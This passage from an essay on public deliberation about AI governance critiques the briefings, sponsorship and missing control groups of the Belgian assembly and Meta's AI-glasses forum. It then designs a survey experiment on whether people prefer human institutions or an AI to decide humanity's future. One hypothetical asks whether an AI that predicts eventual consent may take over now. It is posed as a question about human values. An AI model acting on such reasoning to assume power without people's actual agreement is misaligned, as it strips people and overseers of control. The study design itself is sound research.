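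Briefings can also steer people. The Belgian assembly began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, which alone may have raised trust. One in five participants in the forum on AI glasses agreed that the discussion software sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The Belgian and Swiss members might have reached different conclusions if they had heard different speakers, and testing this would require repeating the assemblies with different briefings.

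Sponsors influence the agenda as well. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and all its forums dealt with products it sells or might sell. Participants could say who should control AI glasses, but none of the proposals was to do without them. Support for user control may suit a manufacturer, since it makes users responsible for misuse. The organizers have an interest too. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) objects that small groups inside companies set the rules for AI behind closed doors, and Siu helps run the Stanford lab that offers an alternative.

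A control group shows how much opinions would have changed without deliberation. If support for user control rose by 13 points among participants and by 4 points among people who only answered the surveys, deliberation would account for about 9 points. Chang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the 2023 forum. For the forum on AI glasses, the Stanford lab compared the two groups' opinions only before the event, so news or repeated questioning could explain some of the change. The Belgian figures come only from the members, with no control group for comparison.

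The surveys on AI glasses and the Belgian questionnaires also measured opinions only up to the end of the event. Some evidence suggests that deliberation on other subjects can have lasting effects. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a weekend to discuss five political issues. About a year later, the participants' voting still differed from a control group's, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. But people can stay engaged in politics without keeping the same opinion about AI, especially when AI changes so quickly.

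The largest gap in this evidence is in the questions people were asked. Someone who insists on controlling a pair of glasses may have no view about who should govern the galaxies, and none of the survey questions described above asked people to suppose that an AI was trustworthy and would produce equally good results.

### A test of the matched-outcomes case

A better test would put the following question to people before they deliberated, immediately afterwards and a year later:

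*In two futures, people are equally healthy, happy, safe and free in their daily lives. In one, human institutions make the major decisions about humanity's future. In the other, an AI makes them. Is one future better, or are they equally good?*

The organizers would randomly vary three details of the story:

| Detail | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Independent experts are 99 percent sure that the AI will remain trustworthy | They are 80 percent sure |
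| Reversibility | A later vote can change the arrangement | The arrangement is permanent |
| Status quo | Humans decide now | An AI has decided for a century |

Combining these details makes eight versions. The versions with 80 percent reliability are not really matched-outcomes cases, but they would show how much distrust contributes to the wish for human control. If 75 percent of people preferred human control at 80 percent reliability and 45 percent did at 99 percent, distrust would explain much of the wish. The organizers should also randomly choose which side presents its arguments first, which would make 16 versions.

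Everyone in a small group should discuss the same version. With 2,400 participants in groups of ten, there would be 15 groups for each version and 120 groups on each side of any comparison, such as reversible against permanent. People in a group influence one another, so 2,400 participants provide less information than 2,400 separate interviews. If opinions within groups were correlated at 0.05, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large. The margin of error for a difference between the two halves would then be about 5 percentage points.

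A control group should answer the same versions without deliberating. Defenders and critics of human control should each write half of the briefing, and no AI company should pay for the event. The survey should ask whether people believed what it told them about the AI. Analysts should include the answers of those who didn't, because disbelief may be more common in some versions than in others, and leaving these people out would make the groups harder to compare.

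A second question would address the view that people must do the reflecting themselves: if the AI has correctly predicted that nearly everyone would accept its rule after long reflection, may it take over now, or must it wait until people have actually reflected and agreed?

| View | Answers that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reflection keeps the wish | Most people prefer human control after deliberating and a year later, even with a reliable AI that already governs |
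| Reflection gives the wish up | Support for human control falls and stays low, and most people come to call the futures equally good |
| People must do the reflecting themselves | Most people say the AI must wait, including many who would accept its rule |
| There is no single answer | Similar groups end up far apart, or the result depends on which side spoke first |

Some results would support two views at once, since people could prefer human control and also insist that the AI wait. Disagreement between individuals would be weaker evidence for the last view than finding that people's conclusions depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, because people who disagree after a weekend might agree after a year. If people accepted AI rule only when voters could end it, they might want to have no master, or they might just want protection against mistakes.

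Even a large and lasting fall in support would not settle the question for someone who thinks people must do the reflecting themselves. The 2,400 participants would have given up the wish after reflecting on it, but everyone else would still have to hear the arguments and decide.
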